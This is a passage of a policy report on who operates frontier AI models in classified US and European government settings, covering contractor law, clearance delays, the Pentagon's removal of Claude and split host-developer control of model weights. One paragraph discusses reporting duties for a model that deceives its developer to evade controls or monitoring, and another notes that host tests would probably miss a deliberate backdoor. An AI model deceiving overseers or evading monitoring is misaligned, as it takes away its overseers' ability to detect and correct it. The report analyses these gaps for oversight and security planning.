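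In the meantime, OpenAI's models have reached military users, including Maven's. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work on 31 August after months of security testing. But neither fact shows whether OpenAI's filters are running on the classified network, or whether any of its engineers can read what the filters flag.

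## Who is responsible when an operator fails or breaks the rules?

A government agency can give orders to its own administrators and punish them. It can deny access to any employee of an integrator or developer, but it otherwise has less authority over them, even if they work in its building every day, because American purchasing rules leave contractors to manage their own staff.

| | Civil servant or service member | Employee of an integrator or developer |
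|---|---|---|
| Who hires them | The agency or armed service | The company |
| Who directs their daily work | A government supervisor or commanding officer | The company's manager, within the contract |
| Who disciplines them | The agency under civil-service law, or commanders under military law | The company |
| Who can remove their access | The host; the government can also withdraw the clearance | The host and the government in the same way; the company can also reassign them |
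| Who hears about a problem | Their supervisors and the agency's security office | The company, which must pass some reports to the government |

An Amazon administrator and an OpenAI engineer are in the same column because the federal rules for cleared contractors (Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations) do not distinguish between them.

The authorizing official answers for the decision to let the system operate, no matter who runs the servers, and no company's employee can take over that role. But the official doesn't supervise the operators and may not hear about a mistake until somebody reports it.

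### What a cleared company must do about its own staff

Under eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures*, a cleared company must name a senior manager who is accountable for its classified operations and cannot delegate that accountability. The company inspects its own security at least once a year, and the senior manager certifies in writing that it has corrected the problems it found. It must also run an insider-threat programme, which collects and reports signs that an employee may be a danger. Government agencies check that these programmes meet national standards, according to eCFR's *§ 2004.24 Insider threat program*.

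Employees who work in a government building must follow the host's procedures for protecting classified information. If the host bans storage devices from the server room, OpenAI can't exempt its engineers.

The company must also report "adverse information" about its cleared employees under eCFR's *§ 117.8 Reporting requirements*. The term broadly means anything, other than rumour, that casts doubt on a cleared person's fitness to keep their access. If the employee works at a government site, the company sends a copy of the report and its outcome to the site's security contact. It must still report after the employee has left, so it can't lawfully avoid reporting by dismissing the person.

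If classified information may have been lost, the company must begin an inquiry immediately. If the inquiry confirms the problem, the company reports it to the agency that oversees its clearance and, at a government site, to the head of the facility. The final report names the people mainly responsible and describes any past losses they caused and any discipline they received. The company must have a graduated scale of penalties, but it decides which one to apply.

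A company must report suspected espionage or sabotage at its own locations to the FBI in writing. When one company works under another's contract, as when a developer is an integrator's subcontractor, each must also report signs that the other cannot protect classified information.

All these reports go to the government, and Part 117 gives the developer no right to similar reports about the host's staff. Suppose a government administrator who can copy the weights has run up gambling debts. The agency's security office may know, but the developer will probably never find out. A contract can require the host to report a breach promptly, as Google's terms do, but by then someone may already have copied the weights.

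Part 117 is also poorly suited to weight theft because it protects classified information, and a commercial model's weights may not be classified. If an integrator's administrator copied only those weights, the integrator would have to report the administrator's dishonesty, but perhaps not a loss of classified information. That could change if the developer had trained the model further on secret documents, because the weights might then be classified.

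### Why an agency cannot manage the developer's engineers like its own staff

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, or FAR, is the main rulebook for federal purchasing. Part 37 of the *FAR Overhaul*, the interim text that agencies now use, bars contracts for "personal services" unless a statute allows them. A contract falls into this category when officials supervise, or appear to supervise, a company's employees as if they worked for the government. The ban is meant to stop agencies from using contractors to get around civil service hiring rules.

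"Relatively continuous supervision and control" of several contractor employees is a common warning sign of an illegal personal services contract. An official can order a specific piece of work and review the result, such as by telling OpenAI to install a new version by Friday and rejecting it if it fails a test. An official who assigns the engineers' tasks each morning, approves their holidays and writes their performance reviews is probably running an illegal personal services contract.

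This makes it harder to supervise engineers on site. The host may log their commands and control their accounts, but it must give most instructions about the work through the contract and the engineers' own manager, who may have no clearance. Part 37 directs agencies to specify the outcome they want, with measurable standards where practicable, rather than how to achieve it. That is reasonable for a cleaning contract but less suitable for a model server, where the host may care a great deal about how an engineer fixes a fault.

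An agency that wants direct control can hire the engineer as an employee or use a statute that permits personal services, such as the one for temporary experts and consultants. The engineer then takes instructions from the agency. But the developer loses the employee, or at least direct control of them, and may be less willing to give them access to its weights.

Some agreements fall outside these rules. The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic was an "other transaction", a type of agreement for prototypes that is exempt from most of the FAR. The Pentagon can choose to write the same limits into such an agreement.

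### Decisions that only the government may make

A second rule bars agencies from contracting out "inherently governmental functions", which are decisions that only the government's own people may make. The rule is in section 7.503 of the *FAR Overhaul*'s interim text, and its examples include commanding military forces and directing intelligence operations.

The FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026), a rule proposed in June, would move the list from subpart 7.5 to subpart 37.3 without changing the policy. Agencies have already signed contracts that use the interim text, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR and DFARS Overhaul*. The wider rewrite was still open in October, when the FedScoop commentary *The government is asking industry to help rewrite how it buys technology* (2026) urged companies to contribute.

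Running a model server is not on the list, and most of the job does not resemble anything that is. An engineer who restarts a server or replaces a disk does not command anyone, even if the model on that server helps to select targets.

An engineer comes closer to taking part in officers' decisions when choosing settings that affect what they see. Suppose a model ranks possible targets and shows an officer only those it scores above a threshold. An engineer who raises the threshold to shorten the list removes some targets from consideration, and lowering it adds some. The same applies to a standing instruction on which intelligence sources a model should trust.

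Before the agency asks for bids, it must determine in writing that none of the work is inherently governmental. The determination should emphasise how far the arrangement restricts officials' discretion when they use the contractor's work. By that test, the threshold is probably acceptable if an officer chooses it, knows what it leaves out and can look at the full list. It is much more doubtful if the engineer chooses it and nobody in command knows it exists.

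Formal approval by an officer may not be enough either. An officer who has to approve 500 recommendations in a ten-hour shift has 72 seconds for each, so in practice will rely heavily on the model and on whoever configured it. No court appears to have ruled on whether a contractor's engineer has crossed the line in this way, and the list does not mention software settings.

Work that only supports one of these functions still needs extra oversight. Part 37 applies this requirement to contracts for analyses and recommendations that can influence government decisions, and a model that writes intelligence summaries seems to fit that description. The agency must assign enough qualified employees to oversee the contractor's work, but it may not have them.

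Part 37 also requires agencies to mark documents that contractors produce. The rule seems to be written for human authors, so it is unclear whether it covers a summary written by a model on a contractor-run server. A label would still help readers who later learned of a fault tell which summaries to distrust.

Two provisions directly affect new versions of a model. On a main contract, accepting or rejecting a contractor's product is a government function, so a developer's engineer may install a new version but an official has to accept it. A second list covers work that can become a government function depending on how the agency manages it, and it includes evaluating another contractor's performance. An integrator that tests a developer's model for the government is doing that kind of work, so it can run the tests, but an official should decide whether the model passes.

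### The developer's duties for weights it has handed over

Large developers publish safety frameworks that describe how they assess dangerous capabilities and protect their weights. These frameworks can also cover copies held by customers. The version Anthropic published in October 2024 committed the company to documenting how its models would meet its security standard even in a partner's environment. However, the framework gives Anthropic no power over a government administrator.

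California's SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish such frameworks and comply with them (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and these apply to a developer that breaks its own framework.

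Both laws require the framework to describe how the developer secures "unreleased model weights", but neither defines "unreleased". If a model counts as released once customers can use it, the requirement ends on launch day, when the weights are still secret and worth stealing. It makes more sense to treat weights as released only when the developer publishes them. On that reading, the requirement covers the copy at Los Alamos. But a developer might still comply with a framework that includes little about security in customers' buildings, since neither law sets a minimum standard of security.

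The duty to report a "critical safety incident" covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft, only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a spy copied the weights from a classified facility and took them abroad, the developer would not have to report it under that provision unless someone was killed or injured as a result.

Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but only if a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, so a military operation that used the model lawfully would not qualify, however many people it killed. A foreign government's use of stolen weights could qualify, because the exclusion covers only the federal government's activity.

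The choice of operator may also affect whether a model's deception must be reported. Both laws cover a model that deceives its developer to evade the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI may have to report the deception if its own engineers monitor the model and are deceived, but the same behaviour seems to fall outside the definition if the model deceives government administrators who run their own monitoring.

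The duty to report an incident falls on the developer, not on the host or an integrator that only runs the model. California allows 15 days from discovery. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe it has. The developer may never learn of an incident if it has nobody inside the facility, and even if its own engineers work there, they may know about it but be legally barred from telling the company's executives, let alone a state office.

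Both laws let developers redact published documents to protect national security, but that provision does not cover the confidential incident reports. Federal secrecy law would presumably override the state duty to file them. The states may also accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule, which would suit classified systems better. New York would still want copies of those federal reports, so the same conflict with secrecy law could arise.

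New York's law applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, regardless of where an incident happens. A theft of o3 in New Mexico might be covered if New Yorkers use o3, while a theft of a government-only model such as Claude Gov might not be.

New York's law also preserves a developer's right to argue that another person or organisation caused the harm. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the statement issued when the governor signed the law says that a report on a model modified by an unaffiliated third party may describe the limits of the developer's knowledge. A host that fine-tunes a model on its own secret data would be such a third party.

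### A bad update under three arrangements

Theft is a crime, but an ordinary mistake is more likely, and it can be harder to decide who is responsible for it. Suppose an intelligence agency uses a model to summarise reports, and the developer supplies a new version. An official accepts it after testing, and the operator installs it on Monday morning. The new version sometimes ignores the end of a long report, so some summaries leave out important warnings. The operator restores the old version on Tuesday evening.

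The servers look healthy throughout, because every query gets an answer on time. The first person to notice is therefore probably an analyst who has read an original report. If 5% of summaries are faulty and analysts check eight a day against the originals, the chance that they have found a fault by the end of the second day is

1 − 0.95^16

which is about 56%. A two-day failure is quite plausible whoever runs the servers.

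| | Host-operated | Integrator-operated | Developer-operated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who investigates first | Government administrators | The integrator's staff | The developer's engineers |
| Whom they tell | Their supervisor | Their manager and the contract's government overseer | Their manager and the contract's government overseer |
| Who pays for repairs | The agency for its own work; the developer if the contract covers defects | The integrator if the contract covers accuracy; it may then claim from the developer | The developer if the contract covers accuracy |
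| Easiest excuse | The developer blames the agency's settings | Each company blames the other | The developer says the agency tested and accepted the version |

Part 117 probably requires no report in any of these cases, because nobody lost classified information or betrayed their trust. The state laws would not apply either, since an authorised update that produces bad summaries is not an attack on the weights. The agency has to work through its own chain of command and its contracts. If somebody suspects that an employee planted the fault, the company has a duty to inform the FBI, which applies most clearly if the tampering happened at the developer's own offices.

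The agency has the most authority over the people who installed the update when it runs the model itself. It can discipline an administrator who skipped a required test, and the authorizing official can demand an explanation from government colleagues. But the developer learns of the fault only if the agency reports it. The agency might send an unclassified description, such as "the model ignores the last pages of long inputs", and the developer might reply that the version works in its own offices. The developer could be right, because the agency's serving software may have cut the inputs short before they reached the model. Finding the cause could take weeks if the developer can't inspect the machines.

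When an integrator is involved, it can blame a failure on defective new weights, while the developer can blame the way the integrator configured them. If the integrator holds the main contract, the agency can make its claim against the integrator and leave the two companies to argue over fault. If the agency buys the model from the developer and the hosting from the integrator, the agency has to work out which contract was broken, and each supplier holds part of the evidence.

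A developer that runs its own model has no other company to blame for a failure. Its engineers may also find the cause sooner, because they can compare the failure with problems they have seen elsewhere. But those engineers work for the company that made the mistake, and may themselves have installed the update that caused the failure. The agency therefore needs its own copy of the logs, made before anyone starts the repair, and somebody who can read them.

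The agency must warn its own readers under every arrangement, because only it knows who received the summaries. If the model writes 400 summaries a day, the agency has to trace about 800, or two days' output, and redo them or check them against the originals. At 20 minutes each, that takes about 267 hours, or nearly seven weeks of one analyst's time.

Whether a company pays for those hours depends on how its contract measures performance. If the contract guarantees only that the service will be available 99.9% of the time, the agency has no claim, because the service was available for both days. If it sets an accuracy standard for summaries, the agency may be entitled to free repairs or a lower price, though the two sides could argue about what counts as an accurate summary.

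The largest loss may come from a decision based on a bad summary. The standard federal clause for commercial purchases generally protects a supplier from liability for such indirect losses once the government has accepted the product. If a commander moved troops because a summary left out a warning, the government would probably bear the loss whether its own administrator, Palantir's or OpenAI's had installed the update. The official who accepted the new version would have to show what tests it had passed.

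## Can the customer keep the model running without the developer's people?

The Pentagon kept using Claude for about seven months after it broke with Anthropic in February 2026, including in the war with Iran. Anthropic's employees could not reach the deployed model during that time, so others kept it running, most likely staff at Palantir and Amazon. A customer can therefore manage without the developer's engineers if one of the world's largest cloud companies helps. Running the model with government staff alone is harder, and only Anthropic could have made the next version of Claude.

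### What the operators have to know

Much of the work is ordinary data-centre work, such as replacing failed parts, patching the operating system and managing accounts. Most large agencies have people who can do it. The specialised part is fitting a very large model onto the machines and keeping it fast when many people use it at once.

Suppose a model has a trillion weights stored at one byte each, so that the file takes up 1,000 gigabytes. A server with eight accelerators, each with 192 gigabytes of memory, has 1,536 gigabytes in all, which leaves 536 for everything else. Most of that goes to the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results that saves the model from reprocessing the whole text before each new word. In a common design, every token (a word or part of one) adds this many bytes to the cache:

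2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

The heads are parts of a layer that work side by side, and the 2 is there because the software stores both a "key" and a "value" for each head. A model with 100 layers, eight heads of size 128 and two bytes per number would need about 0.41 megabytes per token. A 100,000-token file of intelligence reports would then take 41 gigabytes, and the server would have room for 13 such files at once.

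When a fourteenth analyst submits a file, the software has to either make someone wait or discard stored results and recompute them later. The operator can store the cache at one byte per number, which doubles its capacity but may make answers slightly worse, or limit document length, which risks summaries that leave out the end. Newer designs shrink the cache, sometimes by a lot, but the operator still has to choose between speed, capacity and quality, and a bad choice may not set off an alarm.

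Engineers can learn all this on freely available models, because the common serving programs are open source and well documented. But a closed frontier model may come with the developer's own serving software, which few people outside the company have used. The developer can compensate by delivering a package already tuned for one type of server. The host's staff then mostly have to install, monitor and restart it, unless a problem comes up that the manual doesn't cover.

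Claude's deployment on the classified networks is good evidence that people outside the developer can keep a model running, but not that any agency could. Amazon also sells Claude to its commercial customers, so its engineers had practice that government administrators would lack. Los Alamos probably runs o3 itself, but it isn't a typical agency.

The customer needs enough operators to cover every shift, as well as operators with the right skills. A year has 8,760 hours, and one employee works perhaps 1,760 of them after holidays and training, so keeping one position staffed around the clock takes five people. Keeping two operators on every shift takes ten. An agency could save money by having operators on call at home, but they can't fix an air-gapped system remotely.

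### How long it takes to clear an engineer

An initial Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee now takes 243 days on average, according to DCSA figures reported by ClearanceJobs. Opening the case takes 20 days, investigating the applicant takes 97, and deciding whether to grant the clearance takes 126. A Secret clearance takes 197 days, and the decision also takes more than half of that time.

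Older figures are lower partly because they exclude the slowest tenth of cases. Measured that way, the government as a whole averaged 205 days for Top Secret and 92 for Secret, according to *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)*, a progress report from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees changes to vetting. The difference between 205 and 243 days therefore doesn't show that the process has slowed down.

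GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that average times for initial Top Secret clearances lengthened between fiscal years 2022 and 2025. Background investigations have since become quicker, but the Performance Accountability Council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q3)* reports more than 152,000 pending investigations, up from 98,000 in January 2026, and a growing queue usually means longer waits later.

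The council estimates that about 80% of workers can join their agency before the process ends, on a preliminary decision based on fingerprints, clean forms and a few quick checks. This helps the agency fill the job, but it doesn't by itself allow the new engineer to work on a classified server.

Hiring someone who already has a clearance is much faster. The Pentagon takes up to two days to accept a person whom another organisation has vetted, according to the Performance Accountability Council. However, the government now checks cleared people's records continuously, and contractors complained to DCSA that an unresolved alert can stop an employee from moving to a new programme. Even so, saving eight months is a strong reason for agencies, integrators and developers to recruit from one another, which doesn't increase the total number of cleared engineers.

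A company without a facility clearance waits longer. Anthropic's clearance took 18 months. It is unclear whether that was slow, because DCSA declines to give a typical time and *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide on a recruitment site, found no official average. A developer that signs its first classified contract without a clearance might reasonably plan for more than a year before its staff can operate anything.

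### The Pentagon's attempts to build its own team

There seems to be no public count of cleared government engineers who can serve a frontier model, and the evidence of a shortage is indirect. The Pentagon's civilian workforce shrank by nearly 11% between December 2024 and January 2026, and the department lost some 7,600 IT employees, according to Defense News' *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ campaign in push for software engineers*. Most of those employees had probably never worked on a language model, but they included the kind of administrators an agency would train to run one.

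Other agencies are short of people too. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* that CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, had that many people waiting in September. The AI Talent Surge, an earlier government-wide drive to recruit AI specialists, hired about 250 people in a year, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*. Those hires served the whole federal government, and probably few were experts in running large models.

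The Pentagon's main response is War Force, a 2026 campaign to recruit "hundreds" of software engineers, including people who have deployed frontier AI. Recruits must be American citizens who can obtain a Secret or Top Secret clearance, and they will work "down to the unit level", according to the Office of Personnel Management's announcement, *War Force to Recruit Top Engineers to Enhance American Military Technological Dominance*. Pay starts at $125,776 and reaches nearly $200,000, according to the job posting cited in DefenseScoop's *Trump administration announces ‘War Force’ effort*. That is good pay for a civil servant, but AI developers pay experienced engineers considerably more.

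*Pentagon campaign seeks engineers for defense AI and software modernization* notes that the appointments last up to two years and can stretch to four, which raises questions about who will maintain the work afterwards. If clearing a recruit takes as long as clearing a contractor's employee (243 days), the recruit either waits eight months to start or spends a third of a two-year term on unclassified work. A ten-person team serving the model on two-year terms would lose about five people a year, so it would need three or four replacements in vetting at any time to stay the same size.

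The Pentagon calls these recruits forward-deployed engineers, the title the developers give their own. The title suggests that most of the recruits will build tools with military units rather than maintain model servers.

US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo around the world, has already tried something similar. When the war with Iran began, it moved its data scientists and engineers from another building onto its operations centre floor and gave them 24 hours to produce a first working version of each tool. In *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026), Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, says they built about 33 apps in two weeks. One summarised the State Department cables that affected the command's work. Another produced a daily summary of movements in about 15 seconds, a job that used to occupy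 four or five people for hours.

The command's engineers did this work on Palantir's Maven platform, and nothing in Samuelson's account suggests that they administered the underlying models. Samuelson also said that little else on the market could do what Palantir's software does. Building the apps in-house made the command less dependent on outside programmers but more dependent on Palantir, because the 33 apps would need a new platform if Maven became unavailable.

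### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic tested how quickly a government can replace a model it depends on. On 27 February 2026, after the dispute over usage limits, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to do so. On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer told its components to remove the products from all systems and networks within 180 days, by 1 September.

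Many civilian agencies needed only days to stop using Anthropic's models. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude at once, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. An agency whose staff use a chatbot through a website can block the site and give them a different chatbot.

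Claude was embedded in other software at the Pentagon and was the only frontier model on the classified networks. According to Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools*, people familiar with the dispute expected it to take three months or longer to get an equally powerful tool back, and thought fully replacing the capability could take twelve months or more. Operators would have to rearrange the data they fed into the model, work out again how to share data with intelligence agencies that also used Claude, and check that the new models behaved as expected. The Pentagon was reportedly still asking its commands how much they used Claude.

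Swapping the model itself takes minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, and a source close to Palantir called it "simple". But the replacement still had to pass security reviews, and staff had to disconnect Claude from each piece of software separately. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months".

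Kahn also worried about the users. People who had worked with Claude for months knew which of its answers to check twice. They would have to relearn this, the most skilled users most of all, and might keep looking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones.

The choice of cloud added to the difficulty. According to a defence official, Claude got onto the classified networks before its rivals because it was the easiest to install on Amazon's cloud, the largest part of the Pentagon's shared cloud contract. Defense One notes that the other developers had built their models around different companies' clouds and chips, and that moving a model from one to another could undo months of work. An agency that changes developer may therefore also have to change the company that runs the servers, and so lose the staff who know the system.

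On 17 March, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to begin moving off the Anthropic tools in use in Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). Emil Michael told Vincent and other reporters that about 90% of the classified systems had moved by 10 September, and that Maven was among the earlier ones to finish.

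The Pentagon narrowly missed its deadline. It had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products by 5 October, according to the BBC, as relayed by 정 (2026) in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean news report. The report attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude and puts it at about two months, but 5 October is only 34 days after the deadline in the March order. The removal took at most 220 days from Trump's announcement, well within the range that Defense One's sources had given.

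### If Anthropic's engineers had run the servers

The removal was orderly partly because the people who ran Claude did not work for Anthropic. On 27 February, Pete Hegseth banned military contractors from doing business with Anthropic but ordered the company to keep providing its services for up to six months. If Anthropic's own cleared engineers had been running the servers, his department would have had to either replace them immediately or let employees of a company it called hostile keep administrator accounts on classified machines in wartime.

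The Pentagon could not have cleared new engineers in time. A Top Secret clearance takes 243 days on average, two months longer than the Pentagon had allowed for the entire removal. It would have needed engineers who already had clearances, probably from Amazon or Palantir, and they would have had to learn Anthropic's serving software from the people they were replacing.

Anthropic would probably have cooperated. Dario Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it chose to, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Trump also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful. But even if Anthropic cooperated, its engineers could have resigned and left the Pentagon short of operators. If three people left a team of ten, the remaining seven could no longer keep two operators on every shift.

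The later months would have been much the same whoever administered the servers, because somebody would still have had to disconnect Claude from each system, get the replacements approved and retrain the users. But if the developer's engineers had been running the model, the Pentagon might have lost it in the first few weeks, before having a replacement.

A host can reduce that danger cheaply by keeping a few of its own people, or an integrator's, trained to run the system even while the developer's engineers do the daily work. These people need practice and accounts they can activate in an emergency, so somewhat more people will have access to the system.

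### European clouds with local operators

European governments began to worry about losing American technology before the Pentagon began to worry about losing Anthropic. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to a Microsoft email account after American sanctions. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court, but the report led many European officials to ask what would happen to their own systems after an order from Washington.

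France and Germany had already begun to build clouds that run American software with local staff. To keep providers from falling under foreign control, France's security standard for sensitive cloud services, SecNumCloud, limits shareholders based outside the European Union to 24% of a provider individually and 39% together. S3NS, which is controlled by the French defence group Thales and runs Google's cloud software, qualified in December 2025. Bleu, which belongs to the French companies Orange and Capgemini and runs Microsoft's software, was still seeking qualification then. Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the software company SAP, does a similar job for Germany's public sector.

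Amazon chose a different structure for its European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in Germany in January 2026. The operators live in the European Union and work for European companies that Amazon owns. This keeps staff outside the EU out of the system but leaves Amazon in charge of it.

| Cloud | Who employs the operators | Where updates come from | If the American vendor withdraws | Frontier models |
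|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3NS | S3NS, under Thales's control | Google, after S3NS's own checks | The installed version keeps running; Google's updates stop | Gemini would need Google's agreement |
| Bleu | Bleu, owned by Orange and Capgemini | Microsoft, after Bleu's own checks | Microsoft has promised access to a stored copy of its code | OpenAI's models would need Microsoft's and OpenAI's agreement |
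| Delos Cloud | Delos, owned by SAP, and its partners | Microsoft, after Delos's own checks | The same promise from Microsoft | OpenAI's, under a plan announced in 2025 |
| Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon's European companies | Amazon | European staff hold a copy of the source code | Through Amazon's model service; the choice varies by region |

How long such a cloud can run without the vendor is limited more by security than by whether the servers keep working. The servers can process requests without approval from Google or Microsoft, and Amazon says it designed its European cloud to keep operating even if it loses its connection to the rest of the world. But every time the vendor publishes a security fix for its other customers, it reveals to attackers a flaw that is still open in the isolated copy. The local staff might keep the system running for months, but the risk would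 grow the whole time, and a company that estimates in advance how many days the cloud can run alone cannot account for flaws nobody has found yet.

Microsoft keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland and gives its European partners a legal right to use it if Microsoft ever has to suspend service. This helps somewhat, but a cloud platform contains many millions of lines of code, and engineers who have only operated it would need a long time to learn to repair it safely. The arrangement is most useful to a partner that practises building and fixing the software before any crisis.

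Source code is even less help with a frontier model. An engineer can fix an ordinary program by editing the faulty line, but improving a model means training it further, which takes data, computing power and specialised staff. Delos could not produce a successor to an OpenAI model from the code that Microsoft keeps in Switzerland alone.

These clouds also show that a local operator does not automatically get frontier models. The developer has to agree to put its weights on machines that someone else administers. Google's standard air-gapped terms reserve some foundation models for systems that Google operates itself. If Google applied the same restriction to S3NS, S3NS could run nearly everything in Google's cloud except the models a government might want most.

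The clearest plan is OpenAI for Germany, a service for public employees that SAP and OpenAI announced in September 2025 and that would run on Delos Cloud from 2026. Delos's staff would operate the cloud, but the announcement did not specify who would administer the model's serving software or hold the keys to its weights. The German government might therefore have local operators for the building, the machines and the platform but still depend on OpenAI or Microsoft for the model itself.

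### Getting the next version

A host with its own operators, a copy of the weights and the serving software can keep an air-gapped model running after the developer leaves. But having its own operators does not give the host control over getting new versions of the model.

The weights do not change with use, but the hardware that runs them wears out, so the host can stock spares in advance. If the installation has 64 accelerators and 5% of them fail each year, the host loses about three a year, and ten spares would last roughly three years. The host also needs a licence that outlasts the service, or it may have working weights that it has no right to use.

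The host can't stockpile future improvements to the model. Michael said of the AI industry that "every month this industry changes", and he reported that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model. That comparison may have been unfair. If the Pentagon had stopped installing new Claude models after February, its users were comparing an up-to-date product with one that was several months old. But a host that loses its supplier is left with an outdated model, and here that took only half a year.

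The American government found it hard to do without Anthropic's next model. In April, weeks after the Pentagon had called the company a threat, Anthropic announced Mythos, which it offered for finding and fixing security flaws. News reports in the court record indicated that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government gave no evidence to explain why it would work with a company it considered an intolerable risk. The simplest explanation is that Mythos could do things the agency's other models could not.

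The Pentagon's remedy is to keep several suppliers, which helps a good deal. If one developer leaves, the host can move its work to another whose models are already approved and installed, avoiding the slowest part of what happened with Claude. But the host must regularly test its apps on each model, since a prompt written for Claude may give poor results with ChatGPT. With 33 apps and three models, it has 99 combinations to test every time something changes, or at least 33 for each new model.

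Users need more than a good model. One official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the Pentagon's unclassified platform, GenAI.mil, which did not let users build agents or connect the model to their email. A host's own engineers could fix much of this without the developer's help.

Using several American suppliers offers less protection to a foreign government, because the US government could restrict all of them at once with sanctions or export controls, even if the developers wanted to continue. A European host can reduce this risk by using a model from a European developer. In January 2026, the French armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use models from Mistral, a French company. A host can also download a model with openly published weights, which no company can take back. In both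 cases the host's own staff can operate everything, but it may have to accept a model that is less capable than the best American ones, and it still depends on somebody else to train the next one.

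## Can the work be divided so that neither side can act alone?

A host and a developer can divide the work so that no single employee of either can copy the weights or change the running system, provided the hardware keeps administrators out of the model's memory. Today's hardware does this fairly well against software attacks, but not against someone who can open the machine. A military host may also object that a developer who must approve every change could refuse one during a war.

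### Who would do what

Split operation combines two older security methods. Under separation of duties, different people carry out different steps of a task, so the engineer who writes a change doesn't install it. Under two-person approval, two people must agree to a single step before it goes ahead. Separation is weak on its own, because the host could install whatever the developer sends without checking it.

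The table shows one way to divide the jobs. The "sealed region" is the protected memory that confidential computing creates.

| Job | Host alone | Developer alone | One person from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding the hardware | Runs the building, power and network | Nothing | Opening a server's case |
| Administering the machines | Patches and restarts everything outside the sealed region | Nothing | Changing which programs may run inside it |
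| Holding the encryption keys | Keeps one part of the key | Keeps the other part | Releasing the key to a new program |
| Running the serving software | Starts and stops approved versions | Writes and signs the software | Changing the code or the model's standing instructions |
| Running the safety stack | Reads the alerts | Writes and signs the filters | Changing what the filters block |
| Reading logs | Keeps all the logs | Reads the record of administrators' actions | Deleting records |
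| Installing new versions | Tests them | Trains and signs them | Putting a version live |

The machine would refuse any program without digital signatures from both sides. A digital signature is a short code that only the holder of a secret key can compute. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting models from the most capable states, allows only tested and signed code near the weights. It also bans interactive programming there, because an engineer who can type any command can copy a file without a new program.

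The developer can look for attempts to steal the weights by checking the record of administrators' actions, without reading any of the host's prompts. But the host's signature on a new version is only as reliable as the host's tests, which would probably miss a deliberate backdoor.

### How to share a key

One way to share a key is to give the developer a random digit for each digit of the key, and give the host the digit that, added to the developer's, makes a number ending in the key's digit. If the key's digit is 7 and the developer's is 9, the host's is 8, because 9 + 8 = 17. Each side's part is a string of random digits that reveals nothing about the key without the other. This is better than cutting the key in half, which would tell each side half of it. Several people on each side can have access to their side's part, so no particular person has to be on duty.

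The two parts of the key should be combined only inside the sealed region. If they were combined on an ordinary server, an administrator could save the complete key the first time and never need the developer again. NVIDIA, which makes most of the accelerators used for AI, describes a service that checks the hardware's signed proof of its state before releasing a model's decryption key.

Each side could run such a service and have it automatically release its part to any program that both sides have signed. People would then approve each version once, and a server that failed overnight could restart without waiting for staff to approve it again. Behind an air gap, the developer's service would have to run inside the host's building, on a tamper-resistant device that the host could unplug but not read.

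### The example facility with two approvals

In the example facility, where each person has a 0.1% yearly chance of stealing the weights, the risk is about 1.1% if any of the six engineers and five administrators can act alone. If a theft needs one person from each side, and the two sides are independent, it is

(1 − 0.999^6) × (1 − 0.999^5) ≈ 0.6% × 0.5% = 0.003%

or about one chance in 33,000.

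The two sides are unlikely to be that independent. Suppose both log in through the same identity system, the software that checks who people are and what they may do. An intruder who takes it over can pose as both an engineer and a host administrator. If that has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the total risk is about 0.103%, and the identity system accounts for 97% of it. The total is still only a tenth of the original risk, but choosing more trustworthy staff would hardly reduce it further. The identity system's own administrators would add another 0.3% if there were three of them at 0.1% each.

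Each side can run its own identity system instead. An intruder would then have to break into both systems, or break into one and find someone on the other side willing to steal. Thiergart and colleagues apply the same reasoning to network links between sites, which they require to pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers.

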